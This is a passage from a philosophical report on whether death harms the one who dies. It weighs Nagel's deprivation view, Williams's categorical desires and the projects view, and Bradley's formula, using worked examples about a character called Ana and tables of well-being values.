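Some evidence suggests that people take posthumous events seriously when they judge a life. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, asked 68 students to rate short life stories on scales from 0 to 100. In one story, a man called Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. The students rated the goodness of this life 86 on average. In another version, people learn after Alex's death that the drug causes serious birth defects, and his work is discredited. The average rating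 fell to 58, below the 68 they gave to the life of an ordinary man who works hard and enjoys fly-fishing. The rated *happiness* of Alex's life also fell, from 85 to 72, although nothing he could have felt had changed.

These results count against the idea that people ignore what happens after a death, but they do not show that people think posthumous discredit is like death. The students rated how good a *life* was, which may differ from how well off the person was. Alex's drug turned out to do more harm than good, so some students may have been reacting to the damage and not to his lost reputation. Every character in the study died at 75, so the study did not compare discredit with an early death.

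### Which steps the main views reject

The two arguments help to separate the main views about death, because each view has to deny a particular step or accept the conclusion.

| View | Matching-lives argument | Pause argument |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurus: death harms nobody who dies | Accepts the conclusion, but denies that death harms Ana | Rejects step 3, if never waking is like death |
| Projects view | Accepts that the harm is external | Accepts the conclusion: Dev's projects stay unfinished |
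| Deprivation account that compares whole lives | Rejects step 6 | Accepts the conclusion: Dev gets no more good years |
| Death makes people worse off after they die | Rejects step 4 | Accepts the conclusion: Dev is worse off once Carl wakes |
| Destruction is itself a harm | Rejects step 6 | Rejects step 2 if the pause destroys Carl |
| Death is bad for the life but not for the person | Accepts the conclusion, but denies that death harms Ana | Rejects step 3: only Dev's life is worse |

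The projects view can accept the matching-lives argument because Bea finishes her book and Ana does not. On a version that the encyclopedia attributes to George Pitcher, Ana's coming death already thwarts her desire to finish the book while she is still alive. Ana is then worse off than Bea even while their bodies and minds are exactly alike, but the harm is external. It is less clear that an unfinished book is a grave enough loss, or that it differs in kind from damage to her reputation.

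Deprivation theorists who compare whole lives reject step 6 because they deny that a harm must make someone worse off at a particular time. A more general form of this requirement, which the encyclopedia calls the "Epicurean presumption", is that something is bad for a person only if it makes them worse off at some time than they would otherwise have been. Those who think Ana is worse off after her death can accept the presumption, but they have to reject step 4 and assign her a level of well-being, usually zero, for the time when she no longer exists.

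If destruction is itself a harm, there can be damage to Ana's body and mind even if there is no later time at which she is doing badly. The difficulty is that, if the machine destroys Carl by taking him apart, this view implies that it harms him even though he returns and loses no conscious life. A defender could accept this and say that his later years make up for the harm. Or they could hold that only being destroyed *for good* is bad, which is closer to Frances Kamm's suggestion that people do not want their lives to be all over. The machine then does Carl no such harm, but whether it has harmed him once again depends on what happens later.

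## What Nagel says about the loss of life

Nagel's "Death" can be used to support both the projects view and the deprivation account. The essay begins with a disagreement between people who think death is obviously dreadful and people who have no objection to death as such. The second group suspects that those who dread death are confused, because death removes the person who is supposed to suffer the loss.

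Nagel asks only about permanent death and does not argue that death is permanent. He says the question should also interest people who believe in an afterlife, because their view of immortality must depend partly on their view of death. In the version in *Mortal Questions* (1979), he adds that he is discussing only the value a death has for the person who dies, which is also the only value the harm thesis concerns.

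### Bad only for what it takes away

Nagel argues that death has no bad features of its own, so if it is an evil, it must be because of what it takes away. Being alive is a good that people have at each point in their lives, and Bach had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer. But nobody thinks that Shakespeare has by now suffered more from being dead than Proust, who died three centuries later, as he would have if being dead were a bad condition in the same way. People object to losing their life rather than to the state that follows. Nagel sees that this creates a difficulty, because there is no obvious time at which the person suffers the disadvantage.

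Nagel also uses the point to reject a popular explanation of the fear of death, that people try to imagine being dead, fail, and conclude that it must be mysterious and terrible. He replies that it is just as impossible to imagine being totally unconscious, yet people who dread death do not usually dread unconsciousness, provided they do not lose much waking life to it. In a footnote to the 1979 version, he responds to the suggestion that people really mind dying, saying that he would not really object to dying if death did not follow it.

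Nagel does not try to list everything that death takes away, but he mentions perception, desire, activity and thought, which are so general that they help to make up human life. He notes that people widely regard these as great benefits, even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. In the 1979 version, he adds that what remains after setting aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse is still "emphatically positive", because experience itself is good, whatever it contains. Life can therefore be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones, though he allows that enough particular evils can outweigh the value of experience too.

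Nagel asserts that experience is good in itself more than he argues for it. His remark that almost everyone would be indifferent between immediate death and a coma with no awakening suggests that survival without experience is worth little. But that would be equally true if experience were only a condition for having good things. *The Cost of Dying* (Demirli, 2025) appeals to the same comparison while arguing that life is valuable only as a means to experiences, relationships and projects. It is also far from obvious that an hour spent staring at a blank wall, neither bored nor at peace, adds anything to how well a life goes. Ana loses something whether or not bare experience counts, because her forty years would have been good on the whole. The claim matters more for someone whose remaining years would have contained slightly more bad than good.

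### Three objections

Nagel then sets himself three objections:

1. Perhaps nothing can be bad for people unless they find it unpleasant. If so, the mere absence of good things cannot be bad for someone who does not mind it.
2. Death seems to have neither a victim nor a date, as Epicurus argued.
3. Few people regard the time before their birth as a misfortune, so it is unclear why the time after their death should be one.

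The last objection comes from the Roman poet Lucretius. Nagel replies that the same person could have died later and had more life, but anyone born much earlier would have been someone else.

Nagel's general response is that these objections, if sound, would rule out many other misfortunes. If only unpleasant things can be bad for people, then undetected betrayal is not bad for its victim, and an executor who ignores a man's will does him no injury. Nagel also imagines a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. The man's feelings don't show what has gone wrong. Recognising deterioration or damage also requires knowing a person's history. Sixty kilos can be a healthy weight for one person and a sign of a wasting illness in another, depending on what they weighed a year ago.

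He therefore proposes that the subject of most good and bad fortune is a person "identified by his history and his possibilities", and not merely by his condition at the moment. A misfortune need not have a definite place in space and time, even though the person who suffers it does. A footnote in the 1979 version gives an example of a truth about someone that is hard to date. Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but it is unclear when this was true, because Louis died 94 years before Lincoln was born.

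### The brain injury

Nagel's main example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, so he is free from care. Most people would call this a severe misfortune, primarily for the man himself. Yet the objections to calling death a misfortune apply here too. He does not mind his condition. His mental condition is the same as it was when he was three months old, and nobody pitied him then. The intelligent adult has disappeared, so it is not clear who there is to pity.

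Nagel thinks these objections seem convincing only to someone who concentrates on the "oversized baby", who needs just a full stomach and a dry nappy to be happy. Anyone who also considers the person the man was, and the person he could be now, will see a catastrophe. For Nagel, the man is unfortunate because of his history and possibilities. A real infant in the same condition is not unfortunate, because it has not lost an adult mind.

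The brain injury example suits Nagel's purpose better than betrayal does. Cushing, who defends the Epicurean view in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, suspects that readers of the betrayal case cannot help imagining the victim finding out. He adds that the betrayers act with ill intent, so the case may show a wrong rather than a harm. He accepts that neither objection seems to apply to the brain injury, because the man will never understand what has happened to him and the injury may have been nobody's fault.

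In a different reply, Cushing supposes that the man keeps enough of his abilities to say, sincerely, that he does not feel he is suffering. It may then seem presumptuous to insist that he has been harmed, just as it would be to correct a former athlete who says he is as happy as ever now that his body has broken down. Cushing asks whether the original judgement that the man was harmed rests on prejudice against people with mental disabilities. Nagel can partly answer this, because he says that it is bad for this man to have been *reduced* to an infant's condition, not that the condition is a bad one to be in. His claim implies nothing about people who never had the abilities the man lost. But the athlete has lost something too, and may be no worse off. One difference is that the athlete can weigh what he has lost against what he still has, whereas the injury destroyed the man's ability to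 do so.

Nagel says the case of the brain-injured man should convince us that it is arbitrary to count only "nonrelational properties ascribable to him at particular times" as good or bad for a person. The case supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The injury drastically alters the man's brain and mind, so a defender of the intrinsic-change requirement can agree that it harms him. If the man survives, we can even date the harm, because he is worse off on every day when he would otherwise have been thinking, talking and working. Readers who share Nagel's verdict have reason to reject the narrow experience requirement, and to accept that how someone is faring can depend on a comparison with how they might have been. But the case gives them no reason to think that something can harm a person without changing them. To support that claim, Nagel needs his further examples of betrayal and a broken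 deathbed promise. He counts the broken promise as an injury to the dead man.

### Lost life and unfulfilled hopes

Nagel holds that death is bad because it deprives a person of more life and the good things in it. He also holds that things can be good or bad for people partly because they have hopes that may go unfulfilled and possibilities that may go unrealised. He says these matter as much as the capacity to suffer and enjoy, and that any account of death as an evil must be in terms of such hopes and possibilities. Someone who read only that passage could think he held the projects view.

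An unfinished project is usually an unfulfilled hope, so the projects view fits what Nagel says about hopes. But a possibility, unlike a hope, need not have figured in anybody's plans. If Ana would have taken up the cello at 60, her death deprives her of that even if she had never thought of it. The most general possibility that death removes is going on living, so an account based on lost possibilities leads back to the loss of life.

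Two variations on Ana's case separate the two ideas. Suppose she had finished her novel the evening before she died and had no further plans. Her death would leave hardly any hope unfulfilled, but it would still deprive her of forty good years. Suppose instead that she would have lived only a few more months, in misery, but long enough to finish the book. Her death would leave the book unfinished, but it would not deprive her of a good stretch of life, unless finishing it was good enough for her to make up for the misery.

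Nagel probably has mainly the loss of life in mind. He gives no example of a death that is bad for someone because it leaves their work undone. He says a dead man is a suitable object of pity because the man would have continued to live, and to possess whatever good there is in living. When he compares the death of Keats with that of Tolstoy, who reached 82, he measures Keats's greater loss in years and does not mention unwritten poems. In a footnote to the 1979 version, where he worries that his account leaves something out, he describes it as an analysis in terms of "denied possibilities" and does not mention hopes.

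Most readers take Nagel to be a deprivation theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the early proponents of the comparison between whole lives that deprivation theorists use, and Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, also reads him this way. Demirli describes death on Nagel's account as purely an opportunity cost. Demirli takes the idea that death interrupts people's projects from David Furley and Martha Nussbaum and combines it with Nagel's account. Demirli would have less need to combine them if Nagel's account were already about projects.

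An account based on lost life also faces the difficulty Nagel regards as most serious, which is that losing a possibility counts as a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic enough. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and human beings cannot live much beyond a hundred, so perhaps it is no misfortune to die at the end of a normal lifespan. Nagel replies that life makes people familiar with the goods they will lose, and that a person's own sense of the future includes no natural limit. In the 1979 version he adds that if everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the prospect would be no less unpleasant for being inevitable. He concludes that a bad end may be in store for everyone. The projects view would not lead so easily to that conclusion, since some people in their nineties have done everything they set out to do.

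### When nobody is left

The brain injury leaves a living being behind, whereas death leaves a corpse, which Nagel himself says is not a suitable object for pity. Fischer quotes Nussbaum's objection that in Nagel's examples, someone with at least a strong claim to be the victim is still there when the bad thing happens, but in death there is "no subject at all on the scene, and no continuant". She thinks the judgement that the brain-damaged man has suffered a loss gets at least part of its force from his continued existence.

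Nagel admits some doubt about whether the injured man still exists. The answer depends on what people are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three main views. If people are human animals, the man survives, because the same animal is still there. If they are minds, he probably survives as a badly damaged mind. If they are creatures capable of self-awareness that persist only as long as certain psychological features do, the injury has ended his existence.

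Each answer is a problem for the comparison with death. If the man survives, as Cushing points out, it is clear who is harmed and when, but with death neither is clear. If he does not survive, the injury has ended his existence just as death would, and an Epicurean who denies that death harms us can deny, for the same reason, that the injury harmed him.

Someone could reply on Nagel's behalf that people pity the man without first deciding whether he still exists. His friends can grieve for him and think that something terrible has happened to him while having no view about personal identity. If they would judge the same way whether or not he still existed, his survival cannot be what justifies their judgement. But Nussbaum can doubt that they would judge the same way, since the sight of a living man in the bed may be affecting them more than they realise.

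A series of increasingly severe injuries gives another reason to agree with Nagel. The first could destroy a man's ability to do his job, the second could also destroy his speech, the third could leave him like a contented infant, and the last could destroy his brain completely. Each takes more from him than the one before. Anyone who thinks the infant-like man has suffered a great misfortune, but that death harms nobody, must say that his misfortune grows with each injury until the last, which ends it. That view is consistent, since pain can also grow as a wound worsens and then end at death. But the injured man's misfortune was a loss rather than a pain, and the last injury takes the most from him. This argument does not work against Epicurus, who would deny that the contented man was badly off.

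Fischer answers Nussbaum with a different example. Your daughter dies in an accident while trekking in the Himalayas, far from any means of communication, and five minutes later you die of a heart attack at home. Fischer thinks her death harms you during those five minutes, even though you could not realistically have learned of it. He suggests that if something far away in space can harm people who cannot experience its effects, so can something far away in time. The example may show that something can harm you even if you could not experience the harm. But you are alive for those five minutes, just as the injured man may be alive after his injury, so the argument that death harms the person who dies depends entirely on the analogy between space and time.

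McMahan does not rely on that analogy. In his story of the man on a remote island, he finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune depends on whether his life's work collapses shortly before or shortly after the shark kills him. If it does not, a person can suffer a misfortune at a time when they do not exist. But the story is about the collapse of a project, so it supports posthumous harm more directly than it supports the claim that losing forty years of life is bad for Ana.

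Arguments from examples like these face a general problem. As Cyr explains on the Epicurean's behalf, any example of harm other than death will include someone who could have experiences, so an Epicurean can always say that it differs from death in the respect that matters. Cases of posthumous harm avoid this problem, but Epicureans deny that those are harms.

### A misfortune outside the life

Nagel accepts that the evil of death cannot be located within life, and says that this "should not trouble us". He thinks we must be content to say that the man's life is over and that there will never be any more of it. That fact, and not his past or present condition, is his misfortune, if it is one. But Nagel insists that someone must suffer the loss, and that this person must have existed at a definite place and time. Beethoven's childlessness may have saddened him, but it was no misfortune for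 the children he never had, because they never existed. Ana meets Nagel's condition, since she lived for forty years.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of when the harm occurs. Readers disagree about whether Nagel thinks it occurs at an indefinite time, as Cyr holds, or at no time. Either way, the example of Lincoln and Louis XIV shows that a comparison can be true of someone even if it is hard to say when it is true. But Lincoln's height did Louis no harm, so the example cannot explain why a comparison between Ana's actual life and a longer one should matter to *her*. On Nagel's account, it matters because the longer life would have contained more of what is good for her. That explains why she would have had reason to want the longer life, but not how lacking it makes her worse off if she is never worse off while she exists.

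Nagel comes closer to rejecting the demand to locate death's harm in Ana's internal well-being than to meeting it. He treats the misfortune as a contrast between what happened and what could have happened, and denies that it lies in the dead person's condition, past or present. In this report's terms, that makes the harm external. Someone who accepts the intrinsic-change requirement will ask why such a contrast counts as part of Ana's well-being at all. His brain injury example doesn't settle this, because the injury does change the man.

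Demirli connects this dispute to a distinction Rosenbaum drew in 2000 between two ways of valuing things. If we value things *concretely*, something is good or bad for people only if it affects their condition. If we value them *factually*, facts about people can be good or bad for them whether or not they have such an effect. Epicurus values death concretely and Nagel values it factually. Rosenbaum thinks they need not contradict each other, since Epicurus is talking about being dead and Nagel about losing one's life. He also thinks most people care more about concrete harms, such as physical suffering, than about abstract ones, such as damage to their reputation after death.

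Demirli replies that how much people care about a harm does not determine whether it is real. That is true, but anyone who counts both death and posthumous gossip as factual harms still has to explain why death is so much worse. Nagel can appeal to the amount of good life that death takes away. Unfulfilled hopes would explain the difference less easily, because gossip can thwart a person's hopes too.

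## Unfinished projects as the harm of death

Nagel thought death was bad mainly because it takes life away, but he also mentioned the hopes it leaves unfulfilled. The projects view explains the harm of death entirely by those hopes. On this view, Ana's death is bad for her because she wanted to finish her novel and death stopped her. How bad it is depends on how many of her aims it defeats and how much they mattered to her. The loss is clearly Ana's, since the aims were hers.

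The projects view is narrower than the desire theory of well-being. It explains the badness of death by the desires a person already has when they die, whereas desire theorists can also count the fulfilment of desires the person has yet to form.

### Desires that give a reason to live

Bernard Williams developed the best-known version of this view in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Many desires are conditional on being alive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death, a woman who wants to die may still want good food and clothing for as long as she lives, but those desires give her no reason to go on living. By contrast, a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life wants this whether or not he is there to see it, and if he lives he can help bring it about. Williams calls desires like the father's *categorical*.

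Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, defines a categorical desire as one that is not conditional on the person's being alive and that gives the person a reason to go on living in order to make sure it is satisfied. Someone may want the Antarctic ice to last another thousand years, whether or not she is alive, but if she can do nothing to help, the desire gives her no reason to stay alive, so it is not categorical.

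The first condition is easy to misread. Ana can finish her novel only if she lives long enough, but her desire to finish it is not conditional on her living. She wants to stay alive partly so that she can finish it.

Williams thinks people have good reason to condemn a death that thwarts their categorical desires. He also thinks these desires give people's lives meaning and are an important part of their characters. His essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine has lived for more than three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Williams argues that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. Without categorical desires, she has no reason to want more life, so the projects view implies that her death does not harm her.

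The view also suggests a reply to Lucretius's comparison with the time before birth. As the encyclopedia points out, people cannot make plans for their past. If Ana had been born ten years earlier and still died at 40, she would have had no more time to finish this book. Even if she had gained a decade at the start of her life, she would have spent it on other things.

### A life cut off in the middle

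David Furley and Martha Nussbaum defended a related argument, which philosophers call the interruption argument. As Demirli presents it, people organise their lives around plans that take years to carry out, and this gives a life something like the structure of a story. Death is bad, on this argument, because it interrupts that structure, whether or not the person notices.

Williams's version concerns what a person wants, whereas the interruption argument also concerns how the parts of a life depend on one another. Suppose Ana spent two tedious years in archives solely to gather material for the second half of her novel. Her death prevents her from writing those chapters, and it also means that the two years were wasted, like the bad years of the marriage that ends in divorce in Velleman's example.

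Nussbaum partly changed her mind in a 2013 essay, "The Damage of Death". Soifer (2017), reviewing the collection that includes the essay, *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, reports that Nussbaum still thinks Epicurus's argument is flawed, but on slightly different grounds, and that she credits Fischer with some of the change. According to a second review of the collection, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she now sides with the deprivationists, but it also quotes her conclusion that most deaths are bad for people "because they interrupt their cherished projects". Soifer reports that Nussbaum repeats her earlier suggestion that a life's narrative structure contributes to its value, and that death can often reduce this value by interrupting the narrative.

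So she revised her case against Epicurus but kept the idea of interruption. The words "most" and "often" allow for deaths that are bad for some other reason. Her later position looks like a deprivation account in which interruption explains much of what people lose. That position is hard to reconcile with Demirli's treatment of interruption as an alternative to deprivation.

The *Notre Dame* review objects that Nussbaum has not answered Epicurus, who could still ask when the interruption is bad for Ana. Pitcher suggests one possible answer, that it is bad for her while she still has the desire. But even if this answer works, the projects view may be wrong about what the harm is.

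### A colleague finishes the book

Suppose a colleague uses Ana's detailed notes to finish the novel exactly as she had planned, and it is as good as she hoped. If Ana wanted this novel to exist and to be good, she got what she wanted. If the novel was also her only major project, the projects view implies that dying at 40 was hardly bad for her.

This is very hard to believe. Ana might have been relieved to know that the book was in good hands, but the colleague's work does not give her back any of the forty years.

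Suppose instead that Ana would have lived another forty years, revised the manuscript for decades and eventually ruined it. Her death then saves the project, so a view that counts only the project's success has the even worse implication that dying was good for her. But those forty years would have been good on the whole, despite the ruined novel.

Demirli illustrates the same problem with a parent who dies while their child is an infant. A foster family then raises the child exactly as the parent would have wanted. If the harm of the parent's death lay in the failure of the project, this death would do no harm, because the project succeeded.

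Something other than a person's death can also thwart their desires after they die. David Hume wanted his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* to appear after his death, and it was published three years later. Demirli imagines that Adam Smith burned the manuscript instead. Perhaps that would have been a misfortune for Hume, but Smith would have thwarted the desire, since Hume's death was no obstacle to publication.

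It is also unclear whether a project's success is always good for the person who pursued it. Geoffrey Scarre, another contributor to the 2013 collection, discusses someone who identifies herself with the project of saving Venice from the rising sea. He thinks that if the city survives for centuries after her death, she was better off while she was alive. The *Notre Dame* review objects that although the project is hers, and its fate depends on what happens to Venice, it does not follow that *she* is any better off. Caring about Venice may make her a better person, but that does not mean Venice's survival is good for her.

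Some desire theorists can accept this objection. Parfit applied a version of the theory to the exiled parent that counts only desires about a person's own life. On that version, the survival of Venice may not count, but the woman's own contribution to saving it more plausibly does. Defenders of the projects view could therefore repair it by including the person's own part in the project.

### Doing it oneself

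Demirli makes this repair by distinguishing *egocentric* from *non-egocentric* projects. The parent wants the child to grow up well, and a foster family can bring that about. But the parent also wants to be the one who raises the child. Nobody else can do that for the parent, so this second aim remains unfulfilled even if the foster family succeeds.

Demirli bases the distinction on an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods live on different mountains. One throws down manna from the tallest, and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Each knows every fact that can be stated without reference to a point of view, including what each god does, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis used the example to show that knowing one's own place in the world is a special kind of knowledge. Demirli extends the idea from knowledge to facts, and holds that some facts are tied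 to a particular person's experience and agency.

The repair does not require this extension. "Ana finished the novel" is an ordinary claim that anyone can understand and check, and it is false if the colleague finished it. The projects view requires only that Ana want to finish the novel herself, as writers usually do.

With this change, the view no longer implies that the colleague can cancel out the harm of Ana's death. But the harm now depends on how much a person cares about their own role. Consider two medical researchers who die at 40 while working on the same disease. One wants a cure and does not mind who finds it, while the other wants to find it personally. Their colleagues discover the cure a year later. On the revised view, death was much worse for the second researcher because it thwarted her main ambition but not the first's. The second may have lost something extra, but it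 is much less plausible that the first lost almost nothing because she did not mind who found the cure.

One could reply that the first researcher also lost the chance to take part in the search, even if she never specifically wanted to. That seems right, but it implies that taking part would have been good for her whether or not it was among her aims, and that her death is bad because she misses out on it. This is a deprivation account that counts achievement among the good things in life.

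Demirli seems to accept this result, describing the loss as a *deprivation* of egocentric achievements and death as a dual harm that interrupts a person's projects and deprives them of future goods. This risks counting the same loss twice. If finishing the novel is one of the goods that Ana would have had, a deprivation account already includes it. Interruption adds a second harm only if having a desire thwarted is bad for a person in addition to missing out on its fulfilment.

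### Ana lives and the book fails

Now suppose that Ana does not die. She spends another year on the novel, finds that she cannot make it work, and abandons it unfinished. She is miserable for some months. Then she takes a teaching job, makes new friends, eventually writes a different book, and lives to 80.

The desire that Ana's death would have thwarted goes unfulfilled anyway. The same is true of her egocentric desire to finish the novel herself. So if death harms her by leaving that project unfinished, she suffers the same harm in both cases. Yet anyone who cared about Ana would find it easy to choose between them.

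A defender of the projects view could say that the comparison is unfair, because death usually defeats *all* of a person's aims at once, whereas the living Ana loses only one. This explains part of the difference, but not enough of it. Most people want to see their friends again, go on the holiday they have booked and find out how their children turn out, and no ordinary setback ends all of that. But even if Ana's novel, her marriage and her plans to move abroad all failed in the same year, and none of the aims she had at 40 survived, she could find other things to care about over time and have thirty-five good years. Her losses would be awful, but not as bad as dying at 40 would have been.

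The natural explanation is that Ana can start new projects. But she does not yet have those projects at 40, so on the projects view, missing them cannot be part of what makes death bad. Including them would mean explaining the harm by the future that death takes away instead of the aims it defeats.

These cases point to the same problem with treating a project's failure as the harm of dying. A project can fail while the person is still alive, and if others can complete it, they can prevent its failure after the person has died. But a colleague cannot undo the harm of dying by finishing the manuscript, and a disappointed novelist does not suffer that harm by living to 80 after her book fails.

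The fault also makes it harder to accept the projects view's implication that the harm of death is external. If others can finish Ana's project, its success or failure may lie outside her whole life, and her death would then harm her in the same way as a false rumour spread after her funeral.

### People without projects

An infant wants milk and warmth but has no plans. A painless death interrupts no projects and frustrates hardly any desires, so the projects view implies that it is barely bad for the infant, though it may be terrible for the parents.

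Some philosophers could accept this. Velleman says something similar about a cow, which he assumes cannot care about its life as a whole. Many people also think it is worse to die at 20 than at two weeks, even though the infant loses more years. The projects view can explain this, since the 20-year-old has already begun projects. But death can be less bad for the infant and still be quite bad. When parents agree to a painful heart operation for their newborn, they usually believe it is for the baby's sake. If dying would hardly harm the baby, it is hard to see what the baby gains from the pain. The obvious answer, which the deprivation account would give, is a childhood and an adult life with projects of its own.

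The same problem arises with adults. Suppose Otto is 60 and healthy, and has no ambitions left. He gardens, sees his friends and enjoys most days without giving much thought to the next one. Demirli accepts that if someone lives entirely in the present, death would not harm them by interrupting their projects, but adds that it could still deprive them of goods.

Otto may have a relevant desire, which is to go on living. If this desire counts, the projects view no longer implies that his death is harmless. But he wants to go on living because he enjoys his life. If his death is bad only because it thwarts this desire, it would have been harmless had he never formed the desire, even though he would have lost the same days in the garden.

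Temporary loss of interest is an even harder case. Suppose a woman in a severe depression wants nothing, but would recover within two months and live happily for decades. If she dies of a heart attack during the depression, her death thwarts no categorical desires. If she dies just after recovering, it thwarts many. The projects view implies that the first death does her no harm and the second does her great harm, though the first deprives her of slightly more good life. A defender could say that she still has her old desires but the illness hides them. This may be true of many people with depression, but it doesn't help if her old interests are really gone and she would have developed new ones.

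Timmerman presents two further objections to views based on categorical desires. One is that they imply it is not bad for someone who has died a bad death if nobody resuscitates them, presumably because the dead have no desires left to thwart. Suppose paramedics could bring a woman back to decades of good life minutes after she has died, but do not try. On this view, their failure to act takes nothing more from her because her death has already thwarted her desires, yet it seems to deprive her of the rest of her life.

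The other objection is that these views cannot explain why it is sometimes good to prevent someone from existing, or from continuing to exist. An infant who would live only a few months, in agony, has no categorical desires. An account based only on thwarted categorical desires can explain why death would not harm this infant, but not why it would be good for the infant. The deprivation account can explain this by comparing death with the months of pain. Timmerman thinks the deprivation account also does better with people who never come into existence, though that is less clear, because someone who never exists has no actual life to compare with anything.

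Someone sympathetic to Williams could fall back on the more modest claim that categorical desires explain why certain deaths are especially bad, but even this claim has critics. Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel distinguish several things Williams could have meant by a categorical desire. According to Soifer, they conclude that none of them is as useful as Williams seemed to think for understanding why death is bad or why killing is wrong.

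### Trimming one's desires

If death harms people by thwarting their desires, they might protect themselves by changing what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *thanatizing* desires, after the Greek word for death. Ana would replace every desire that her death could thwart with a conditional one. Her desire to finish the novel would become a desire to finish it *if she lives*. The projects view implies that once she has done this, her death cannot harm her.

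The strategy relies on a distinction that Bradley and McDaniel also discuss, between thwarting a desire and cancelling it. Suppose someone wants an umbrella if it rains, and the day stays dry. The desire is cancelled because its condition never held, so it is neither thwarted by the lack of an umbrella nor fulfilled by the dry weather. Ana's trimmed desire has to work in the same way. If it were instead a desire that she either die or finish the novel, dying would fulfil it, which is clearly not what she has in mind.

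Cancellation explains why the trimmed Ana's death would not thwart her trimmed desire, but it does not make her death harmless. If she lived, she would be as glad as ever to finish the book, and she would have the same forty good years. Her new attitude may benefit her by sparing her some anxiety while she is alive, but it is hard to believe that it leaves her with nothing to lose.

Luper (2013), in *Adaptation*, argues that trimming is self-defeating, meaning that it is no better for a person than the evil it was supposed to prevent, and may be worse. His main point, as the encyclopedia explains it, is that trimming only addresses the way death stops people from fulfilling the desires they have. Death also stops them from forming new desires that they would otherwise have fulfilled.

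Suppose that finishing the novel is worth 10 to Ana and that having the desire to finish it thwarted is worth −10. Suppose also that if she lives, she will form and fulfil later desires worth 60.

| | If Ana lives | If Ana dies | What death costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her ordinary desires | 10 + 60 = 70 | −10 | 80 |
| With trimmed desires | 10 + 60 = 70 | 0 | 70 |
| With no desires worth fulfilling, now or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

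Trimming removes the 10 that comes from a thwarted desire. The other 70 remains, because it consists of good things Ana gets only by living. To reduce the harm of death to zero, she would have to make sure that a longer life contained nothing good for her, and then she would lose the 70 even if she lived.

Luper's argument does not rule out more modest changes. The encyclopedia recommends avoiding projects that nobody could complete in a normal lifetime, which seems sensible. Setting out to read every book ever published adds a disappointment to a person's life and little else. But this advice only prevents pointless failures, so most of the harm of death remains.

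The argument is a good answer to anyone who hopes to escape the harm of death by wanting less, but it defends the harm thesis by giving up the projects view. Ana's present desires don't include the 60 in her later years, and she may never have thought of the things she would have wanted at 65. If missing them is part of what makes her death bad, then death is bad because of the goods it prevents, and desire fulfilment is just one theory of what those goods are. Luper's argument is therefore a deprivation account that uses a desire theory of well-being.

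A defender of the projects view could refuse to count the 60, and Williams gives some support for this. He thinks an endless life is desirable only if the future is suitably related to the aims a person has *now* in wanting to survive. Otherwise, he thinks, the person has no basis for judging that future worth having. If he is right, the prospect of fulfilling desires she has yet to form, unconnected with her present aims, gives Ana no reason to want to live.

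This is probably the main disagreement between the projects view and the deprivation account. Williams's condition is most convincing in extreme cases. Someone might reasonably be indifferent to living a thousand more years as a person whose interests and values they would find repellent. But ordinary lives change a great deal too. A six-year-old may want above all to own a dog and drive a train. By 30 she may care about neither, and may love a husband and a profession that she could not have imagined as a child. If she dies at six, her parents will think that she has lost the life she would have grown into, including the parts she was too young to want.

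## The loss of future good life

A child who dies at six loses a marriage and a profession that she was too young to want. On the deprivation account, that loss counts in full because the harm of her death depends on the life she would have had, regardless of what she wanted when she died. Bradley (2007), in *How Bad Is Death?*, suggests that the deprivation account might be considered the "received view" of why death is bad.

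Events often harm people by keeping good things from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death gives the example of someone who misses a joyous occasion because a sedative has made her unconscious. The sedative causes no pain, but it is bad for her because she would have enjoyed the occasion. McClure, in *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, argues that death is bad in this same ordinary way, and borrows another example from Guy Fletcher. A senior academic stops a brilliant junior colleague from taking up a prestigious fellowship because he wants her to teach a course for him. She still has a satisfying career, but he has harmed her, since the fellowship would have made her life better still.

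### Bradley's formula

Ben Bradley gave the idea an exact form in his book *Well-Being and Death*. Luper (2009), in *Well-being and Death*, a review of the book, explains how it works. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone. The value of a world for Ana is the total value of the intrinsically good things she gets in it, less that of the intrinsically bad things. The value of an event for Ana is then:

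*value of the event = value for Ana of the actual world − value for Ana of the nearest world in which the event does not happen*

The nearest world is the one most like the actual world in other respects. The event is bad for Ana if the result is negative and good for her if it is positive. Since only what Ana gets counts, the formula in effect subtracts the value of the life she would otherwise have had from the value of her actual life. Bradley is a hedonist, so he counts only pleasures and pains, but the formula works with any theory of what is good for people.

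Suppose Ana's first forty years were worth 300 to her. If she had not died, she would have had thirty more years at +10 a year and then, as her health failed, ten years at −5. The table also gives a second version of her future, in which thirty years at −10 come before ten at +5.

| | First 40 years | Next 30 years | Last 10 years | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's actual life | 300 | none | none | 300 |
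| Longer life, mostly good | 300 | 300 | −50 | 550 |
| Longer life, mostly bad | 300 | −300 | 50 | 50 |

If Ana would have had the good future, the value of her death is 300 − 550, a loss of 250. If she would have had the bad one, the value is 300 − 50, a gain of 250. On this account, death is therefore not always bad, even when some good years lay ahead. The value also depends on when she dies. In the first version, dying at 70 instead of 80 would have been better for her by 50, because she would have missed only the ten bad years.

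Her first forty years appear in both lives, so they cancel out. Bradley points out that, on this account, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the life before it was. That conflicts with the common thought that a death is less tragic if the person had already lived well or accomplished great things. A deprivation theorist can reply that people who say this are judging how fortunate the person was overall, not how much they lost by dying. But if Velleman is right that later events can redeem earlier ones, a longer life could change what the first forty years contribute. Those years would then not cancel out, and one would have to compare the two lives as wholes.

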